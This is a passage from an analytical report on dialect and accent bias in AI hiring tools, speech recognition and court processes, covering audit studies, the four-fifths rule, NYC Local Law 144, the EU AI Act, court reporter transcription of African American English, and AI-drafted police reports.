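Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, found much smaller effects in a similar task. They played recordings of people reading set texts to 12 models that can process speech, and asked each model to review the speaker as a senior HR manager would. The review had to cover competence, manner, cultural fit and recommended pay. A language model then sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers measured how far these differed between accents:

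score = 100 × (average distance of the groups from the overall average) / (1 − 1/number of groups)

The distance is half the sum of the differences in how often each category occurs. For example, with two groups, a model that recommended high pay for 40% of one group and 50% of the other, and average pay for everyone else, would score 10. A score of 0 means the groups got identical results.

Lin and colleagues used two collections of recordings and gave the models four other tasks. The table shows the average score of the 12 models.

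| Task | 406 speakers, one recording each | 24 speakers, 400 sentences each |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest hobbies for the speaker | 12.3 | 8.3 |
| Profile the speaker as a shopper | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| Write a story about the speaker | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Cast the speaker in a film | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Review the speaker as a job candidate | 2.3 | 2.0 |

With the first collection, four models scored exactly 0 on the job task, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and only one had a significant gap. With the second, seven of the 12 models had significant gaps, though all the gaps were small. The models may show less bias about hiring than about hobbies, perhaps because their developers have worked harder to reduce it in hiring.

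The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Everyone in both of Lin's collections spoke English as a second language, so the researchers compared, for example, Spanish accents with Korean ones. A model that marked down every foreign accent equally would have scored 0. The University of Washington test included American and British speakers, and that was where its gap appeared.

A score of 0 can also mean that the recordings gave a model little to judge. The speakers read a set paragraph instead of answering an interview question, so a model may write the same bland review for everyone. Lin and colleagues dropped any category that occurred fewer than ten times, which reduces noise but can also remove rarer stereotypes, especially from a set of only 406 recordings.

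Many hiring tools assess speech indirectly. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) describes companies that automatically transcribe interview answers and then score the text for clarity, keywords or sentiment. It adds that speech recognition misinterprets some Black speakers and others who don't use "standard English". An applicant's dialect can therefore lower the score through transcription errors, even if the scoring model is unbiased.

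Such errors can affect human reviewers too. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated speakers in videos with automatic subtitles and gave lower ratings when the subtitles contained mistakes. The penalty was the same for standard and non-standard accents, but the two accents differed only slightly, and a stronger accent might have produced a different result. Even if reviewers penalize each mistake equally, they will mark down one group of applicants more often if the software makes more mistakes with that group's speech.

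### Interview transcripts

In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) tested language models on transcripts of realistic interviews. Job seekers in India and the UK recorded answers to five typical questions, such as "Tell me about yourself". The researchers transcribed the recordings, replaced names and places with neutral labels, and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to rate 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts from 1 to 5.

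Both models gave the Indian transcripts lower scores than the UK transcripts for hireability, overall impression and storytelling. Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian group and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK group. The gap was still 0.44 points in hireability and 0.83 in storytelling after a regression controlled for sentence length, reading ease, variety of vocabulary, and words such as "maybe" or "clearly".

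This may be a penalty for Indian English, but the two groups also differed in ways that should affect an interview. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older and probably had more experience to talk about. English was the first language of everyone in the UK group. The regression also did not control for answer length. People who say more repeat more words, which lowers the measure of vocabulary that Rao and colleagues used. Transcripts with less varied vocabulary scored higher for storytelling and self-promotion, so the models may simply have given longer answers higher scores. Speech recognition could also have added errors to the Indian transcripts, although most of the errors the researchers found in a manual check were in names, which they had removed.

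In a second experiment, Rao and colleagues changed only the candidate's name in each Indian transcript to suggest a different gender, caste or region. Caste and region had no significant effect on GPT-4o's ratings, and small effects of gender disappeared in a stricter test. This experiment was properly matched, but it tested names instead of language.

For *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of interview questions and answers to test how models react to small differences in wording. Models gave lower ratings to answers that hedged, for instance with "I think", even though the content was equivalent. Hedging isn't a dialect, and an employer might reasonably prefer a confident colleague. But the same design would work for dialect if speakers of African American English (AAE) reworded the answers and other AAE speakers checked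 that the content hadn't changed.

### Written applications

No published audit appears to have compared complete job applications in AAE and Standard American English (SAE). *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* warns that AAE speakers could rank lower and get fewer interviews, but it infers this from how models rated tweets. Törnberg came closer to such an audit by asking whether the writers of short self-introductions were hireable.

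The closest test using written language comes from lending. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B approved loan applications in formal language more often than the same applications in casual language, by about four in every hundred (a difference of 0.044). Tone came up in only 2.4% of the model's explanations, so an auditor reading them would almost never learn that wording had affected the decision.

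Hiring decisions can be equally hard to trace from the model's explanation. In another example from the same study, a model rejected a résumé for a job at Meta, and its explanation cited a lack of IT experience. After the researchers added fluency in Spanish and some translation work, the model approved the résumé, and its new explanation cited as strengths the data management and cloud database skills that were already in the original.

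Some hiring tools give dialect very little chance to affect their results. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) traces how information moves through one recruitment system, which extracts items such as job titles from a CV and matches only those. It finds no way for non-standard language to affect the matching itself. The extraction step could still misread an unusual phrase, and a recruiter or client who sees the full CV can react to its language. Even so, removing free text before scoring reduces the risk from any dialect bias a language model has learned. It also prevents applicants from explaining anything a job title leaves out.

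### What an audit of names or race can miss

Auditors commonly change only the name on an application. Knowledge at Wharton describes an experiment that changed the names and pronouns in otherwise identical résumés and interview transcripts. The language models in the experiment rated women and people of colour more favourably than White men.

Törnberg also found a slight preference for typically Black names, but a bias against AAE. A test that varies only the names keeps every sentence in the same variety of English, so an employer who relied on it could conclude that a tool slightly favours Black applicants even though it rejects those who write in AAE.

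The four-fifths rule can also miss a dialect penalty when only some Black applicants write in AAE. Suppose a tool selects 50% of people who write in SAE, whatever their race, and 20% of those who write in AAE. If 20 of every 100 Black applicants write in AAE, the tool selects 4 of those 20 and 40 of the other 80, or 44 in total. If all White applicants write in SAE, it selects 50 of every 100. The impact ratio is 0.88, which is above the 0.8 threshold, so the tool passes even though AAE writers are less than half as likely to be selected as SAE writers.

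In this example, the ratio falls below 0.8 only when more than a third of Black applicants write in AAE. Few applicant pools are likely to reach that share, since many speakers avoid the dialect in formal settings. An auditor would have to compare applicants by dialect as well as race to find the penalty. Real applications could be hard to sort by dialect because the dialect classifier is unreliable outside tweets. Matched texts avoid this problem because the auditor already knows which version is in AAE.

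### What the law asks auditors to examine

Federal agencies use the four-fifths rule to enforce Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII prohibits racial discrimination but does not list dialect as a protected trait, so a penalty for AAE would show up under the rule only through its effect on Black applicants' selection rates.

Federal agencies have weakened their enforcement of the law on disparate impact, which covers rules or tools that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, telling agencies to give such cases low priority. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the EEOC would close its pending disparate impact complaints. In 2026 Bommasani and colleagues considered the order's effect on future policy unclear. Applicants can still sue employers, because Congress wrote disparate impact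 into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor audit the tools every year and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. For tools that give scores, the ratios compare the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

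These audits have the weakness that the pymetrics data exposed. The city's guidance allows a vendor to supply figures from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge them all. An auditor who applied that example to the two imaginary jobs above would report a ratio of 1.00. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately. They also cite research on a more basic problem, employers' wide discretion to decide whether the law covers them. Even a careful audit under this law would cover selection rates but not the text a model learned from.

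The European Union's AI Act classifies most systems for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk, and Article 10 requires their providers to examine training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. The article doesn't mention dialect, but a provider planning to sell a screening tool in Bavaria would have reason to check how much of its data came from Bavarian speakers and how their answers were labeled.

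The duties do not apply yet. Bommasani and colleagues give August 2, 2026 as the starting date, but an amendment has since postponed it to December 2, 2027 for hiring systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Which data Article 10 covers will probably depend on how the supplier built the tool. A supplier that fine-tunes a model on past hiring decisions has a labelled dataset to examine. If the supplier only prompts a general model, it may have no training data of its own, and the article's requirements apply only to test data when a provider develops a system without training a model. It is uncertain whether regulators will treat the general model's pretraining corpus as part of the hiring tool's training data, and the supplier usually cannot see that corpus. The supplier could still include matched answers in Bavarian and standard German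 in its test data, which would reveal any dialect gap.

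## Dialect in courts and sentencing tools

American courts used risk scores long before language models became common. A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again, and a judge may consider it when deciding on release or a sentence. Two of the best-known tools, the Public Safety Assessment and COMPAS, take no free text as input, so skewed web text cannot affect their scores. Dialect can still affect a case when people transcribe and judge what a witness says, or when newer software processes speech and text.

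### What the risk scores use

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) informs decisions about release before trial. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, published by APPR, a project that helps courts use the tool. APPR lists nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. A fixed, public point system converts these into scores. All nine factors come from administrative data, so the defendant's way of speaking does not directly affect the scores. Stanford Law School (2019) reports that adding answers from interviews did not improve the predictions.

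COMPAS collects much more information. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, a federal profile of the tool, lists 137 items and an hour-long assessment that requires an interview. The items cover criminal history, family, friends, work, housing and attitudes. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009), a guide by the developer, describes one scale that estimates the risk of missing court. That scale relies mostly on earlier missed court dates, general criminal involvement and unstable housing, and produces a score from 1 to 10.

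The software receives coded answers, but the person who codes them has usually heard the defendant speak. On a COMPAS questionnaire that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016, the interviewer records, from observation, whether the person is a suspected gang member. An interviewer who associates African American English (AAE) with gangs could tick "yes" more often for its speakers. To test for this, an auditor could record one person giving the same interview in AAE and Standard American English (SAE), then have different interviewers code each version.

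COMPAS has also long been disputed over race. In 2016 ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that among people who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both findings can be true if the recorded reoffending rate is higher in one group, and that rate depends partly on whom the police arrest. An outcome audit can measure such disparities, but they come from the records, the choice of factors and the differences between groups, not from a language model's training text.

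APPR notes that a judge who receives a PSA score can also read the arresting officer's report and hear arguments from both sides. The report and arguments contain people's own words or someone else's version of them.

### Court reporters and police transcripts

In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested how accurately 27 Philadelphia court reporters, a third of the city's official pool, transcribed AAE. Each reporter transcribed 83 everyday AAE sentences, according to Defender Network, and the researchers also asked for paraphrases to check comprehension.

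The reporters' certificates require at least 95% accuracy. *Testifying While Black* gives the reporters' accuracy in the test as 82.9% for words and 59.5% for sentences. In 31% of cases, the transcription changed who did something, what they did, or when or where they did it. Most of the reporters' paraphrases were also wrong, though the published figures differ. *Testifying While Black* gives a failure rate of 77%, while King and Rickford (2023), in *Language on Trial*, give an accuracy of 33%, which would mean a failure rate of 67%.

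Comparing the sentence figure with the 95% standard exaggerates the reporters' errors, because a single mistake makes the whole sentence count as wrong. A reporter who got 95% of words right, with errors scattered at random, would get only about 70% of seven-word sentences completely right. Word accuracy is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the reporters made more than three times as many errors as their certification allows. All the test sentences were in AAE, so the study compares the reporters' accuracy with a professional standard, not with their own accuracy on SAE. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), Black court reporters paraphrased better and made fewer syntax mistakes, but there were only seven of them, about 26% of the sample.

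A count of the mistakes doesn't show how serious some of them are. The first example below comes from the Philadelphia test. The other three come from *Language and Linguistics on Trial* (Rickford and King, 2016). Two of these are from a police transcript of a 2015 jail call in California, which the paper compares with the recording, and the last is from a British police interview with a speaker of Jamaican Creole.

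| What the speaker said | What the transcript had | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "That cop partner been got transferred" | "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred" | Adds a name and loses the meaning "a long time ago" |
| "They done tore that room up" | "They just tore that room up" | Turns a completed action into a recent one |
| "I'm fitna be admitted" | "I'm fit to be admitted" | Turns "about to be" into "suitable to be" |
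| "mi drap a groun" ("I fell to the ground") | "I drop the gun" | Gives the speaker a weapon |

An interpreter checked the British transcript against the recording and caught the error. An AAE speaker in a US federal court is unlikely to have that protection, because the rules require interpreters only for people who speak mainly "a language other than English". The US Drug Enforcement Administration, however, advertised for nine AAE translators in 2010 to help agents understand wiretapped calls. Rickford and King point out that investigators had recognised a need for translation, but the courts had not done so for witnesses and defendants.

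A suitable audit is to have transcribers who know AAE transcribe a sample of the court's recordings again and mark every difference from the original that changes a fact. The court should use at least two transcribers, since even careful ones can disagree. No language model is involved at this stage, but any errors in the transcript will be in the input to any model that later summarises it.

### Automatic speech recognition

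Courts were already using speech recognition to help transcribe hearings in 2020, according to Stanford News (2020). Researchers usually measure its accuracy by the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken

The "Ben" transcript has one wrong word out of six, an error rate of 17%. The measure weights that error the same as a harmless one, such as "a" for "the".

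In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was equally large when both groups said identical phrases, so the researchers traced it to the acoustic model, the part that matches sounds to speech units. The acoustic model learns from recordings, so if its training data caused the gap, the remedy would be more varied recordings, not a better collection of web pages.

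Error rates have fallen since then, but the gap remains in most systems. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open systems on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine. The most accurate system, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.5% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. For OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, the rates were 10.2% and 9.4%, too close to establish a difference.

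By these figures, the gap in the best system is 5.7 points, down from 16 in 2020, but the ratio between the groups' error rates has risen to three from less than two. The two tests used different kinds of speech, so this comparison is only a rough measure of progress. A court should look at both numbers, because the gap in points measures how many extra errors a Black witness's transcript will contain, while the ratio reflects how unevenly the groups have benefited from improvements.

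Newer systems often use a pretrained language model to turn the processed audio into text, so skews in the web text used to train that model could affect the transcript. Ginjala and colleagues expected this to widen the racial gap but did not find that it did. In one such system, Granite-Speech 8B, the ethnic group with the highest error rate had 2.3 times the rate of the group with the lowest. The ratio was 3.1 to 4.0 in three versions of Whisper, which has no separate language model. However, all the speakers read from the same script, so they could not use their own grammar. A language model trained mostly on SAE might distort a transcript most when a witness leaves out "is" or uses "been" in the AAE sense.

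Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, compared two features of AAE in 10,036 stretches of natural speech by 223 people from the CORAAL interviews. One was leaving out "is" or "are", as in "they walking", and the other was dropping the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tes'".

Leaving out "is" or "are" raised the error rate across the whole stretch of speech, while a dropped consonant mostly affected its own word. When both occurred, their effects added up, with no sign that either made the other worse. Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

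The result for the missing verb is more reliable because people had checked those labels by hand. Software identified the dropped consonants, and it agreed with one human annotator 64% of the time and with another only 41%. The five systems were small or old, and none was built on a large language model. Some of the extra errors may be harmless, since a system that writes "they are walking" has added a word without changing the meaning.

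*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2026) puts more weight on pronunciation. It found that vowel differences were associated with higher error rates, especially for African American speakers, and concluded that pronunciation remains a main source of bias in commercial systems. Both explanations may be right for different recordings.

Waiting for better systems is risky. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. The gap between standard accents and the worst-served accent shrank significantly over time in only two sets. In some cases, a newer generation of systems had an error rate 65 points higher for a minority accent. The recordings covered regional and second-language accents, not AAE, but the results show that a court would need to repeat its audit after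 each update.

A court could audit the software by comparing its output with checked transcripts of the court's own hearings. The court should report errors separately for utterances with and without particular AAE features, as Mojarad and Tang recommend, and count the errors that change a fact.

### Whether listeners believe a witness

An accurate transcript does not guarantee a fair hearing. In 2012 George Zimmerman, a neighbourhood watch volunteer in Florida, shot and killed Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black teenager. Rachel Jeantel, a friend of Martin's, had been on the phone with him until moments before his death. She testified for nearly six hours at Zimmerman's trial in 2013, longer than any other witness. The jury acquitted Zimmerman after more than 16 hours of deliberation. One juror later called Jeantel "hard to understand" and "not credible", and another said nobody had mentioned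 her during the deliberations.

Many people online called Jeantel's speech incoherent. Rickford and King analysed almost 15 hours of it and found the regular patterns of AAE, with possible Caribbean influence. The table shows how often she left out three endings that SAE requires.

| Ending | Example | Times left out |
|---|---|---|
| -s on a verb | "It make him hungry" | 119 of 120 |
| Possessive -s | "his daddy fiancée house" | 107 of 113 |
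| Plural -s | "a couple second later" | 42 of 157 |

Someone who was just making mistakes would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Other AAE speakers also leave out the plural ending much less often than the other two endings.

One trial cannot isolate the effect of dialect. Jeantel's voice was sometimes hard to hear, the jurors had no transcript to consult, and they may have had other reasons to discount her testimony. King and Rickford accept that no single factor explains the verdict.

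King and other researchers later ran a controlled test, described in *Dialect on Trial* (2022). A 32-year-old Black professor from California recorded a two-minute account of his weekend, written to resemble an alibi, in both AAE and SAE. Each of 116 students heard one version, with no information about the speaker. Those who heard AAE thought he was less educated and more likely to be in a gang, but they did not rate him as less credible or trustworthy. Speaking SAE did not protect him from every stereotype, since most students in both groups thought he had no college degree.

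The follow-up study, also called *Dialect on Trial* (2024), found that listeners judged the speaker to have worse character and a greater criminal tendency when he used AAE. In *Dialect on trial*, Kurinec and Weaver (2019) ran an experiment closer to a trial. They gave mock jurors a summary of an ambiguous case with a recording of a defence witness or defendant, and varied the speaker's race and dialect separately. According to King and Rickford, these jurors did find AAE speakers less credible, and they returned more guilty verdicts. Dialect may matter more when listeners must decide on limited evidence.

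Language models convicted AAE speakers more often in hypothetical trials run by Hofmann, King and colleagues. The models could have learned to associate AAE with guilt from text like the online comments about Jeantel, though nobody has traced their verdicts to such comments.

### Language models in police reports and judges' work

Police departments already use language models to draft reports. Axon, a maker of body cameras, launched Draft One in 2024. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, a language model turns the transcript into a draft, and the officer edits and signs it. A 2025 California law, in force since January 2026, requires police to disclose such use and keep the first draft.

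Dialect can cause errors at both steps. In a deposition, Jeantel said "I been knew I was the last person to talk to Trayvon", with stress on "been", which meant she had known for a long time. A transcript does not normally show stress. Even if the transcript has every word right, a language model may change the phrase to "I knew" and lose the timing. The preference for SAE that researchers found in six open models makes this kind of unflagged correction plausible, but that experiment did not involve police reports.

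An auditor could have one person who speaks both dialects record the same witness statement once in each, then run both recordings through the software. AAE speakers would compare each draft with the audio and count changes to who, what, when and where, as Jones and colleagues did. Repeating the test with a correct typed transcript would separate the language model's errors from those of speech recognition. California police must now keep first drafts, which would let an auditor check real cases as well.

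Some judges and their staff also use these tools. In a 2025 tax case, British tribunal judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the documents and said he had checked the summaries. In October 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that members of their staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity on draft orders that contained errors. None of these disclosures concerned dialect. The tax case was decided on written documents, which would be unlikely to include an AAE speaker's testimony.

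A summary of testimony would be riskier, because a model could leave out a detail it had misread or describe a witness as "confused". A matched guise test would suit this use. Readers would compare the facts and the descriptions of the witness without knowing which summary came from which dialect. To test a tool that scores a witness's voice, an auditor would need matched recordings instead, as in the tests of accent in job interviews.

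Unlike these documented uses, Hofmann and colleagues' use of language models to decide guilt and choose sentences was only an experiment. UChicago News reports that they strongly oppose doing this in practice.
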